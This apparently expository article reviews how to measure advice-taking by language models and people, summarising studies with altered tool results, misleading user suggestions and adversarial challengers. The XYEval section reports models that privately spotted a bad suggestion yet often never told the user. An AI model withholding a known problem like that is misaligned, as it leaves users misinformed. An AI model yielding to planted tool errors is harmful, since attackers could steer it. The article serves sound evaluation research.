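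Discrimination still has to be scored within each level, but comparing levels is the right way to measure advisor learning if the agent had to infer each advisor's reliability. The agent needs a way to recognise each advisor, such as a name, and the experimenter should assign names at random so that they reveal nothing about reliability.

Telling a model how reliable an advisor is doesn't test whether the model can learn this for itself. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) told two language models, Gemma and Qwen, how often a predictor was right and which of four options it had chosen. Both models shifted substantially towards the predictor's choice when its stated accuracy was 25%, which is no better than chance, and even when it was 0%, which should count against the choice. A stated accuracy of 1% moved them more than one of 5%. Labels such as "expert" don't test learning either. *Who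 Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) randomized whether each source agreed with the correct answer, and acknowledges that its experiments therefore measured sensitivity to how a source was described. It calls for tests in which sources have a stable reliability that a model can learn.

### Estimating reliability from a track record

If the agent finds out after each step whether the advice was right, it can represent its knowledge of r with a beta distribution. It starts with Beta(1, 1), which treats all values of r between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each piece of right advice adds 1 to the first parameter, α, and each piece of wrong advice adds 1 to the second, β. The agent's estimate is the mean of the distribution:

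estimate of r = α / (α + β)

An agent with an accuracy of 0.70 should follow the advisor in a disagreement when this estimate is above 0.70. Here is a short run:

| Step | Distribution before the step | Estimate of r | Choice if they disagree | The advice turns out to be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | Keep own answer | Right |
| 2 | Beta(2, 1) | 0.67 | Keep own answer | Right |
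| 3 | Beta(3, 1) | 0.75 | Follow | Right |
| 4 | Beta(4, 1) | 0.80 | Follow | Wrong |
| 5 | Beta(4, 2) | 0.67 | Keep own answer | Right |
| 6 | Beta(5, 2) | 0.71 | Follow | |

At step 5 the agent ignores an advisor that has been right three times out of four. This is reasonable because four outcomes are weak evidence of the advisor's reliability, and the agent's own answers are fairly good.

Plotting the follow rate against r at successive steps shows whether an agent is learning. For the beta learner, the chance of following the advisor in a disagreement is:

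| Outcomes seen so far | r = 0.9 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 92% | 53% | 19% | 3% |
| 20 | 99% | 42% | 2% | 0% |

The line is flat at first and becomes steep as evidence accumulates. An agent with a fixed habit would have a flat line throughout.

A slope alone is not enough evidence of learning. In disagreements, the discriminator follows 65% of the 0.9 advisor's advice and 33% of the 0.3 advisor's, only because the better advisor is right more often. Its line slopes from the first step and never gets steeper. Plotting right and wrong advice separately makes the difference clearer. Learning which advisor is reliable raises the follow rates for both kinds of advice from a good advisor, whereas judging which advice is right produces a gap between the two rates.

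An agent can learn something even if nobody tells it the right answers, because a good advisor agrees with a competent agent more often:

agreement rate = (1 − a) + r(2a − 1)

With an accuracy of 0.70, the agent agrees with the 0.9 advisor on 66% of steps and with the 0.3 advisor on 42%, so agreement is weak evidence of which advisor it has. If it has the 0.9 advisor, finding out whether one piece of advice was right shifts the log-odds between the two by about as much, on average, as seven steps of observing agreement or disagreement. If the agent's own accuracy is 0.50, it agrees with any advisor on 50% of steps, so agreement is no evidence of the advisor's reliability.

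### Advisors whose reliability changes

The beta learner assumes that r is constant, so its estimate falls slowly if the advisor gets worse after a long good record. Suppose an advisor has been right 90 times in 100 and its reliability then drops to 0.3. The estimate would need about 49 more steps, on average, to fall to 0.70. After a record of 18 right answers in 20, it would need about nine.

The agent can adapt faster if it multiplies both counts by 0.9 before adding each new outcome, which gradually reduces the weight of old evidence. The estimate then falls below 0.70 about four steps after the same decline. But three errors in a row are now enough to make the agent reject an advisor whose reliability is still 0.9. A test that changes the advisor's reliability midway therefore measures how quickly an agent adapts, but it also needs a stretch of constant reliability to measure how often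 the agent wrongly rejects a reliable advisor.

*Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) measured both in simulations where agents chased a moving target while a suggester recommended moves. Each learning agent kept a probability for each of five levels of suggester quality, from random to nearly perfect, rather than a single estimate. Without suggestions, an agent averaged −10.7 points per round. An agent that took suggestions without modelling their reliability averaged −3.3 with a good suggester and −13.7 with a poor one. The learning agent averaged −2.8 with the good suggester and −8.0 with the poor one, performing as well as an agent that knew the suggester's quality from the start.

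The researchers then changed the suggester's quality partway through. An agent that assumed a 5% chance of change at each step recovered much faster after a decline than one that expected no change. But it scored worse (−12.6 compared with −11.3) when agents had to ask for suggestions and the suggester was always random. It asked 5.75 times per round on average, while the agent that expected no change soon gave up and averaged 0.33.

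People also track changes of this kind. In *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems* (Diaconescu, Stecy and colleagues, 2020), 48 volunteers predicted the colour of a card using past draws and video messages from a better-informed advisor. The advisor's motivation to help varied, so the advice was stable in some phases and changeable in others. Participants followed the advice less often in the changeable phases, and their ratings of its helpfulness fell from 75% to 50%.

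The model that best fitted their choices included both an estimate of the advice's current accuracy, updated after every draw, and a "social bias", a constant leaning towards the advisor regardless of the advisor's record. Fitting both lets an experimenter separate this bias from learning about the advisor in one person's choices, though the result depends on the model being right.

### Comparing an agent with a copy that has no memory

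A simpler way to remove habit is to run the same agent without its history. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) did this in a game where four agents must combine their answers into a password. Checking a teammate's puzzle costs a coin, and an agent that submits a wrong password dies. Three of the agents were copies of the model under test, and Chen scripted the fourth. The memoryless version reasoned normally within each game but remembered no earlier ones.

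| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Checks per game, with memory and a reliable partner |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 learned much more from experience than GPT-5.4-mini did. GPT-5.4-mini appears to trust its teammates more in the last column, but mostly because it hardly checked anyone even without a history. The counts include checks on all the teammates, so they measure trust in the team, not just in the scripted partner.

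Chen also varied when the scripted partner failed. After two failures in a row, Claude Sonnet 4.6 directed 57% of its checks at that partner. When the same number of failures were spread far apart, the share was only 24%, about the same as with no history. A beta estimate depends only on the number of failures, and a learner that forgets old evidence should react more to the spread-out schedule, which included a more recent failure. Chen suggests that the models store trust as a compressed story, in which two adjacent failures mark a partner as unreliable. Each failure schedule had only ten runs.

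### Changing the history and nothing else

In addition to their main scenarios, Chu and Huang tested the effect of evidence directly with 36 pairs of histories. The histories in each pair contained the same earlier actions but differed in what the model had seen its partner do or in the rules that produced the evidence. The best choice differed between the two histories in 31 pairs and was the same in five. The five matter because an agent that changes its choice whenever the evidence changes would pass the other 31.

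Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each correctly changed or kept their choice in all 36 pairs, but they chose the best action in both halves of only 35, 31 and 34 pairs, respectively.

One pair involved choosing a contract for a partner. The best choice was to keep the basic contract after a success and switch to one that rewards performance after a failure. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance contract after a success and a still more protective, guaranteed contract after a failure. They were too cautious both times, but they responded to the evidence by moving in the right direction. They would get full credit if scored only on whether their choice changed, and no credit if scored only on whether they chose the best action.

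### Knowing who is reliable and using that knowledge

A more direct test is to ask the agent which advisor it considers most reliable. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, showed models five past questions along with four peers' answers. In the adversarial version, one peer was always right and the other three were always wrong. The history didn't include the correct answers, so the models had to judge the peers' records using their own knowledge.

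A model that guessed would name the right peer 25% of the time. On questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, the five models named it 82% to 100% of the time. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash named it 85% to 92.5% of the time, but two small Qwen models did so only 40% to 52.5% of the time. The small models probably knew too little science to tell which past answers were right. The GPQA test had only 40 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

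A model may identify the reliable peer but not use that knowledge when it answers. Zhou and colleagues tested for this by reversing the peers' reliability at test time, so that the peer with the good record was wrong and one with a bad record was right. A model that relies on records should do much worse after the reversal.

In an earlier experiment with two peers, Qwen 2.5-3B saw the history and the peers' current reasoning together. After training, its accuracy on mathematics problems fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% when the researchers reversed the peers, because it was mostly judging the current answers. The researchers then split the task into two steps. The model summarised each peer's record without seeing the current question, then answered using that summary. With this method, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 96.7% to 46.7% on MMLU-Pro after the reversal. It scored 85.6% alone, so it had given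 up many answers it would have got right without help. GPT-5-mini fell only from 85.6% to 81.1%, close to its solo score of 80.0%.

Gemini's drop is only partly a failure, because it is reasonable to trust a peer that has been right five times out of five, and the reversal penalizes agents that do. The test shows how an agent weighs a peer's record against the content of the peer's answer, but a good agent needs to consider both.

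*BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026) estimates whether an answer is right by adding a term for how reliable the advisor is on similar questions, a term for evidence in the answer itself, and a constant. It updates the weights by Bayesian regression whenever it receives feedback on whether an answer was right. Unlike a single r, the advisor term can be high for one subject and low for another.

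The researchers tested the system by replacing a growing share of the advisors' answers with wrong ones. On the harder group of tasks, Qwen3-14B was right 66.5% of the time alone. When all the replacements were misleading, it scored 50.6% with ordinary advice and 68.6% with the reliability memory. As the advice got worse, the share of questions on which it consulted the advisors fell from 90% to 21%. When nearly all the advice is wrong, the model can score 66.5% by ignoring it, so most of the memory's benefit in that condition could come from learning how reliable the advisors are, without judging individual answers. With half of the answers replaced, the model scored 71.6% with the memory, five points higher than it did alone.

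### People and a consistently wrong assistant

Experiments show that advisor learning and discrimination do not always occur together in people. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had 123 students answer 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which argued for an answer the researchers had chosen. On the first four, the assistant was always right, right half the time, or always wrong, depending on the student. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student, and whether it was right did not depend on its record. The students saw the correct answer after each conversation.

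On the fifth question, students adopted the assistant's answer 95% of the time if its earlier answers had all been right, 80% if half had been right, and 61% if all had been wrong. This shows that they had learned how reliable the assistant was. But they followed 76% of the right advice and 82% of the wrong advice on this question, so there was no sign that they could judge the advice itself on these questions, about which they had felt very unsure.

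A second experiment left out the correct answers, and the effect of the record disappeared. Students followed the assistant 90%, 88% and 89% of the time. The third experiment assigned 420 students at random to see the correct answers or not. Some students had a conversation with the assistant, and others saw only a one-line hint. The last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant was always wrong. The table gives the share who followed it, which is 1 − s.

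| Condition | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, correct answers shown | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, correct answers not shown | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, correct answers shown | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, correct answers not shown | 19% | 16% |

Neither difference was statistically significant when students were not given the correct answers. When they were, the students who had met a good assistant were the most likely to give up a right answer. This is a drawback of learning which advisor is reliable, because a good record makes an advisor's occasional errors more persuasive.

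The design also prevented students from using agreement to learn how reliable the assistant was. The students had been right on exactly half of the first four questions, and the assistant agreed with them on exactly half. The formula for the agreement rate implies that, in this case, agreement gives no information about the assistant. Outside the laboratory, people who know more about a subject might learn something about an advisor from agreement, even without being told the answers.

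Trust seems to start high and fall when people see errors. A high starting point might explain why 61% of students in the first experiment still followed an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row. Suppose a student begins with Beta(8, 2), as if the assistant had been right seven times out of eight. Four errors lower the student's estimate of its accuracy only to 8/14, or 0.57, which is still above the students' own accuracy of about 0.50 on the last question. The assistant's arguments may also have helped, since conversations were much more persuasive than hints.

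The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors, who were other participants arguing for assigned answers. Everyone taking advice saw the correct answers. The table shows how often they followed the advisor on the last question, first by the advisor's record and then by whether the current advice was right.

| Advisor | Always right before | Right half the time before | Current advice right | Current advice wrong |
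|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 55% | 78% | 63% |
| Another participant | 51% | 45% | 65% | 33% |

With GPT-5, the advisor's record made a difference of 35 points and the quality of the current advice made a difference of 15. With human advisors, the differences were 6 and 32 points. The record clearly mattered more for GPT-5 than for human advisors. The evidence that people were better at judging human advice is weaker, because the gap between 15 and 32 points could be due to chance.

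How well people judged the AI's advice also depended on how confident they were in their own answer. Jones and colleagues combined the four experiments, using only questions on which whether the advice was right was independent of the AI's record. Among people who were 50% confident, right advice was about 1 percentage point more persuasive than wrong advice. Among those who were 90% confident, the difference was about 17 points, almost entirely because people who were confident and correct were harder to talk out of their answer.

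## What tests of language models and people show when right and wrong advice are scored apart

Abbasloo and Cheng's study of language models under challenge reports two of the three main scores, accuracy over all steps and the average of h and s. The third, accuracy on disagreements, can be calculated from its other figures. The study's 17 challengers also differ widely in reliability, although the researchers didn't set the levels in advance.

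### Models that give way to almost any challenge

After a model gave its first answer to each of 327 questions, each challenger wrote a case against that answer, and the model assessed the case before giving its final answer. The challengers were 15 outside models, a saved copy of the untrained model and the model itself. They were told to dispute the answer even when it appeared correct, so strong models often argued for wrong answers.

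The researchers compared three versions each of two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B: the original, one trained only to get its first answer right, and one trained by their own method, Self-Disagreement. In that method, the model answers a question, argues against its answer, judges whether the opposing answer is correct, and then gives a final answer. It earns rewards for a correct first answer, a correct judgment and a correct final answer.

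| Model | Accuracy over all steps | Kept right answer (s) | Yielded to right challenge (h) | Accuracy on disagreements | No-skill floor | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 63.5% | 53.3% | 84.1% | 62.3% | 70.9% | 0.37 |
| Qwen, accuracy only | 63.2% | 50.0% | 83.6% | 58.9% | 73.5% | 0.34 |
| Qwen, Self-Disagreement | 75.8% | 88.9% | 53.3% | 80.4% | 76.0% | 0.42 |
| Gemma, untrained | 52.1% | 25.1% | 93.2% | 62.7% | 55.2% | 0.18 |
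| Gemma, accuracy only | 51.0% | 21.1% | 92.8% | 49.3% | 60.6% | 0.14 |
| Gemma, Self-Disagreement | 67.4% | 89.5% | 55.4% | 76.6% | 62.0% | 0.45 |

I calculated the last three columns from the published figures. They cover the disagreements in which exactly one side was right.

Before training, the two models had almost the same accuracy on disagreements, 62.3% and 62.7%. But Qwen was much better than Gemma at telling right challenges from wrong ones, with a J of 0.37 against 0.18. Qwen's accuracy still fell below its floor, because its own answer was right in 71% of the disagreements and it gave up nearly half of those right answers. Gemma gave up three quarters of its right answers but still beat its floor, because its challengers were right more often than it was.

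Training for accuracy alone raised Gemma's first-answer accuracy from 40% to 58%, but its final accuracy fell by a point because it gave up so many right answers when challenged. Similarly, during Qwen's training run, its first-answer accuracy rose from 67.6% to 71.4%, while the share of right answers it gave up rose from 31.8% to 38.9%.

Self-Disagreement raised final accuracy by about 12 points for Qwen and 15 for Gemma. Abbasloo and Cheng divide each gain into a part that comes from facing easier situations, such as getting the first answer right more often, and a part that comes from handling the same situations better. They call the second part skill, which accounts for 11.1 points of Qwen's gain and 14.8 of Gemma's.

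The term "skill" is too generous, because the calculation weights each situation by how often it occurs. Never changing its answer would gain Qwen 8.2 points of "skill" and Gemma 5.8, without either model judging any challenge. Qwen's J rose only from 0.37 to 0.42. That comparison isn't quite fair either, because each version defended its own first answers and so faced different disagreements.

### Better judgement or more stubbornness?

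To remove this difference, the researchers gave every version the untrained model's first answers and the same written challenges. Each version wrote eight final answers per exchange.

| Model | s | h | Average of s and h | Log odds ratio | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 53.4% | 84.0% | 68.7% | 1.80 | 0.72 |
| Qwen, accuracy only | 51.7% | 85.1% | 68.4% | 1.81 | 0.75 |
| Qwen, Self-Disagreement | 89.4% | 58.3% | 73.8% | 2.47 | 0.83 |
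| Gemma, untrained | 24.8% | 93.2% | 59.0% | 1.51 | 0.60 |
| Gemma, accuracy only | 22.3% | 94.6% | 58.4% | 1.61 | 0.63 |
| Gemma, Self-Disagreement | 89.4% | 63.0% | 76.2% | 2.73 | 0.86 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of keeping an answer when it is right with the odds of keeping it when the challenger is right:

odds ratio = [s/(1 − s)] × [h/(1 − h)]

A blind policy has an odds ratio of 1, so its log odds ratio is 0. The AUC here is the probability that a right challenge makes the model switch in more of the eight runs than a wrong challenge does, counting ties as half.

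Self-Disagreement scores highest on every measure of discrimination. Its average of s and h is 5.1 points above the untrained Qwen's (95% interval 2.4 to 7.7) and 17.2 points above Gemma's (14.8 to 19.6). J rises from 0.37 to 0.48 for Qwen and from 0.18 to 0.52 for Gemma.

The training also changed the models' trust bias, from yielding too readily to favouring their own answers. Under the equal-variance model, these average rates imply that the criterion (c) moved from −0.45 to 0.52 for Qwen and from −1.09 to 0.46 for Gemma. By the same calculation, sensitivity (d′) rose from 1.08 to 1.46 for Qwen and from 0.81 to 1.58 for Gemma.

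Abbasloo and Cheng tested whether the change in bias could explain the improvement. On nine public benchmarks, with challenges from Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, they pushed the untrained model towards its first answer until it switched as rarely as the trained one. The trained Gemma still averaged 10.4 and 7.0 points higher against the two challengers. The trained Qwen averaged 17.7 and 9.9 points higher, though matching its switching rate took a stronger push than planned. Telling the untrained models to keep their answers helped much less. The best of three such instructions raised the average to 70.3% for Qwen and 61.8% for Gemma on the original 327 questions.

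The trained models' odds ratios were above 1 against each of the 17 challengers separately, and the lowest were 4.3 for Qwen and 2.4 for Gemma. Recognising which challengers are strong, without judging individual arguments, could also raise the pooled odds ratio, but it would not raise the ratio against a single challenger.

Another method, persuasion-balanced training, changed only the bias. It trains a model to accept persuasion towards right answers and resist persuasion towards wrong ones. Abbasloo and Cheng tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B that the method's developers had trained and released. Its s was 15.1 points higher than the original model's and its h was 14.7 points lower, so their average rose by only 0.2 points. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 46.9%, which could be mistaken for a small improvement in judgement if reported alone.

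### Why the two penalties are equal

During training, Self-Disagreement subtracts 0.5 from the reward both when the model gives up a correct answer and when it rejects a correct challenge. Abbasloo and Cheng penalise both because penalising only the first would make the model's answers stable by training it not to revise them.

Raising the penalty for stubbornness to 2 when training Qwen lowered s by 5.3 points and raised h by 6.5, so their average barely changed. The relative size of the penalties therefore mostly sets the model's threshold for yielding. The log odds ratio fell by 0.18 in the same comparison, while the average held nearly steady, because the two measures imply different curves of h against 1 − s.

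If training penalizes accepting a wrong challenge and rejecting a right one equally, whichever kind of challenge is more common still has more influence on the model. This suits a developer who wants the highest accuracy when the two mistakes do equal harm. It also means that training on mostly wrong challenges encourages a model to reject challenges even when they are right.

Whether a stubborn model looks better depends on the challenger. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the most reliable challengers, the untrained Gemma had a final accuracy of 76.3% and the trained one 72.3%. Against their own critiques, the untrained model scored 30.9% and the trained one 57.7%. An experimenter who used only GPT-5.6 Sol would have concluded that training made the model worse.

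The paper also compares each model with the no-skill floor for each challenger. The untrained Qwen fell below this floor against 11 of 16 challengers, by as much as 17.6 points. The trained Qwen fell below it against 3 of 17, by at most 2.3 points on average over its training runs.

### Tools that return wrong results

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with three tools: a web search, a second language model that summarised documents, and a program that ran code. They altered what the tools returned, so a search about Germany's chancellor, for instance, might name Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor.

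They measured how often the wrong content reached the model's final answer, which they call the adoption rate. They also calculated this rate for only the items that the model could answer without the tool, and call it the override rate. A model qualified on an item if at least two of its three unaided attempts were right. The averages for plausible errors were:

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
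|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summarising model | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The override rate is the better measure of misplaced trust, because a model that doesn't know an answer has little reason to doubt a plausible search result and may only give another wrong answer if it rejects it. The override rate is close to 1 − s, so s is about 0.44 for search, 0.73 for summaries and 0.67 for code.

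Being able to solve a problem didn't reliably stop a model from adopting a wrong result. GPT-5.4-nano solved 93.6% of the arithmetic problems unaided but adopted wrong results on 60.2% of those it could solve. Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 94.0% unaided and did so on only 7.1%. Gemini may be better at spotting errors, or it may trust its own arithmetic more, and its response to correct results would help to show which.

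Both rates measure only how a model handles wrong results. A model that ignored every tool result would score a perfect 0% on each, but it would answer only the questions it could answer unaided, which averaged 55% in the search test. When testing remedies, Yang and colleagues also measured accuracy when the results were right. Instructions to verify results lowered adoption for all three tools and largely preserved that accuracy. It isn't the same as h, because it includes questions that the model already knew how to answer.

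*When to Trust Tools?* has the opposite emphasis and counts errors in which the model ignored a correct tool result. These made up at least 15% of errors for every combination of model and dataset. The measure penalizes a model that ignores every tool result, but a model that follows every result makes no errors of this kind. The measure also depends on how many other errors a model makes, because it is a share of all errors, not of the occasions on which the tool was right.

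To remedy this, the researchers used the model's confidence in the code it had written. An added instruction tells the model to accept the result if its confidence is above a set threshold and to think again if it is below. Average accuracy rose by 4.1 to 7.5 points across eight models. If the tool is usually right, a general increase in trust could have produced the same gain.

The same model can trust tools both too much and too little, so the two papers do not necessarily conflict. A model with an h of 0.6 and an s of 0.6, for example, would reject 40% of right results and follow 40% of wrong ones. The papers also tested different models, and those in *When to Trust Tools?* had special training in mathematical reasoning with code.

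### Counting false alarms

Counting how often a model rejects correct results helps show whether it is rejecting everything. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 31 mathematics problems with and without one altered tool result. They tested the models with no special check, with a requirement to reconsider the answer, and with either of two optional checks.

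| Model and policy | Accuracy after a wrong result | Right results flagged as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku, no check | 72.4% (21 of 29) | not measured |
| Haiku, required reconsideration | 100% (28 of 28) | 3.2% (1 of 31) |
| Haiku, optional second reviewer | 79.3% (23 of 29) | 0% (0 of 31) |
| Sonnet, no check | 81.5% (22 of 27) | not measured |
| Sonnet, required reconsideration | 100% (27 of 27) | 3.2% (1 of 31) |
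| Sonnet, optional second reviewer | 80.0% (20 of 25) | 0% (0 of 31) |

Required reconsideration therefore recovered every answer, with one false alarm per model, and neither false alarm led to a wrong final answer. If we treat the last column as 1 − h and accuracy after a wrong result as s, Haiku's J is 0.97 with required reconsideration and 0.79 with the optional reviewer. This conversion is rough because a model can flag a result and still use it, or correct it without flagging it.

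The sample is too small to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. One false alarm in 31 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 17%, and none in 31 with a rate of up to about 11%. The problems were also easy enough to solve mentally, so a model that distrusted every result could have scored well on accuracy whether or not the result was altered, and only its false alarms would have revealed the distrust.

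Some of the recovery may not reflect judgement either. The researchers altered at most one result per attempt, so a model that repeated the same calculation got the right answer the second time, as happened in 11 of the 55 attempts where reconsideration was required. A tool that was wrong every time would be a harder test.

### Bad suggestions from users

The advisor can also be the user. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added a plausible but misleading suggestion to tasks from six benchmarks and tested five models. The name comes from the "XY problem", in which a person asks for help with an attempted solution, X, when the real problem is Y. For most of the benchmarks, a language model with access to the correct solution wrote the suggestions.

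The largest relative drop was 46.7%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench, where its success rate fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 67.9% to 61.7% on the same benchmark. The suggestions did no harm in one case, on the programming tasks of SWE-bench Pro, where Gemini 3.7 Flash went from 61.5% to 63.0%.

Every added suggestion was wrong, so a model that ignored them all would show no drop, which makes the remedies hard to interpret. A general warning about misleading suggestions eliminated Gemini 3.7 Flash's 20% drop on Terminal-Bench and reduced its drop on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, from 26.5% to 7.3%. The warning may have made the model better at judging suggestions or just less willing to take them. The suggestion writer had the correct solution, so it could have written helpful suggestions too. Comparing how the model responds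 to helpful and misleading suggestions, with and without the warning, would separate the two explanations.

The drop in score also doesn't measure the follow rate, because an agent can accept bad advice during a long task and still succeed. When Wu and colleagues told models always to follow the misleading suggestion on SWE-bench Verified, another set of programming tasks, the models still solved 50.2% to 60.6% of the tasks. They could run tests, notice that the suggested change had failed and try something else. Measuring h and s would therefore require a record of what the agent did with each suggestion.

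The models also sometimes failed to act on problems they recognised in their private reasoning. On τ²-bench, three Gemini models recognised the problem with the suggestion in 92.1% of conversations on average, but in 23% to 34% of those cases they never told the user.

### What a blanket refuser would score

Several of these measures would give a perfect score to a blanket refuser (the never-trust agent) or a blanket follower (the always-trust agent).

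| Measure | Advice it covers | Blanket refuser | Blanket follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption and override rates (Yang and colleagues) | Wrong only | 0%, the best score | 100%, the worst |
| Drop in score (Wu and colleagues) | Wrong only | No drop | A large drop, unless it recovers later |
| Right results ignored (*When to Trust Tools?*) | Right only | Many | None, the best score |
| Accuracy after a wrong result, with false alarms (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi) | Both | Good accuracy if it can solve the problems alone, 100% false alarms | Poor accuracy, no false alarms |
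| Average of s and h (Abbasloo and Cheng) | Both | 50% | 50% |

One-sided tests are still useful. If an attacker might control a tool, a developer needs to know how often a model follows the tool's wrong results. Before choosing a remedy, the developer also needs to know how often the model follows right results. Otherwise, a remedy that makes the model reject everything would look ideal.

Varying the advisor's reliability provides part of this missing information, even when a study reports only accuracy. Feng and colleagues tested a reliability memory by replacing a growing share of the advisors' answers with wrong ones. An agent that rejected all advice would score 66.5% at every level of replacement, the same as Qwen3-14B working alone.

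| Share of answers replaced | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 69.8% | 65.6% | 60.4% | 55.2% | 50.6% |
| Advice with reliability memory | 76.1% | 72.8% | 71.6% | 69.9% | 68.6% |

If a model's responses to right and wrong advice stay the same, its accuracy should fall in a straight line as wrong advice becomes more common. With ordinary advice, accuracy fell in a nearly straight line, by four or five points at each step, so the model probably wasn't adapting. With the reliability memory, accuracy fell by 3.3 points at the first step and by less than 2 at each later step, as the model consulted its advisors less often. The memory also helped when none of the answers had been replaced, which a tendency to refuse advice would not explain. These results show that the system adapts, but they don't give h and s at any one level.

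### People using a biased diagnostic aid

Separate rates can also reveal large changes in how people use advice. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 people decided from lists of symptoms whether imaginary patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. They gave a diagnosis, saw a decision aid's diagnosis and could then change their own.

Each person used two versions of the aid. The researchers had trained one on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other mostly on dengue cases. They chose 30 right and 30 wrong diagnoses to show from each version, so the two were equally accurate in the experiment, but the second diagnosed dengue far too often.

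| Aid's training data | Right advice followed (h) | Right answer kept against wrong advice (s) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Mostly dengue | 0.12 | 0.75 | −0.13 |

I calculated the J values. Training the aid mostly on dengue cases lowered h by 43 points and raised s by 17, and both differences were statistically significant. With the balanced aid, J was close to the 0.14 implied by the average rates in *Beyond AI advice*.

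Accuracy alone could have hidden the change completely. If the aid had been right in 28% of its disagreements with people, these rates would have produced about 57% accuracy with either version. If it had been right in half of them, the floor would have been 50%, and people would have scored 56.5% with the balanced version and 43.5% with the other.

With three possible diagnoses, a negative J does not necessarily mean that people followed wrong advice more often than right advice. A person who abandons a right answer for the third option, which neither they nor the aid had proposed, lowers s without following the aid. Someone who chose every final diagnosis at random would have an h and an s of one third each, and so a J of −0.33. The figures are also averages of individual people's rates, some of which may come from few cases.

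von Felten and colleagues suggest that people noticed the aid's systematic errors and stopped relying on it. The instructions offer another explanation. They described dengue as very rare and mentioned only six locally acquired cases in Europe. Someone who believed this had good reason to reject a diagnosis of dengue, but it was much more common among the experiment's imaginary patients. People may have been using a base rate that was right for Europe and wrong for the test. Separate rates for each diagnosis would help to tell whether they distrusted the aid or just its diagnoses of dengue.

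The biased aid influenced people even though they rejected most of its right advice. As the trials went on, they chose dengue more often even before seeing its diagnosis. The rates h and s are calculated as if the first answer were the person's own. If earlier advice has already changed that answer, some of the aid's influence will look like agreement and won't be counted in either rate.

People's stated opinions of an advisor can differ from whether they follow it, so those opinions don't solve this problem. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, students rated the assistant that had always been wrong only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but most still followed it. In the third experiment, students who never saw the correct answers rated the bad assistant as less persuasive and more deceptive than the good one, but an assistant's record had no clear effect on whether they followed it.
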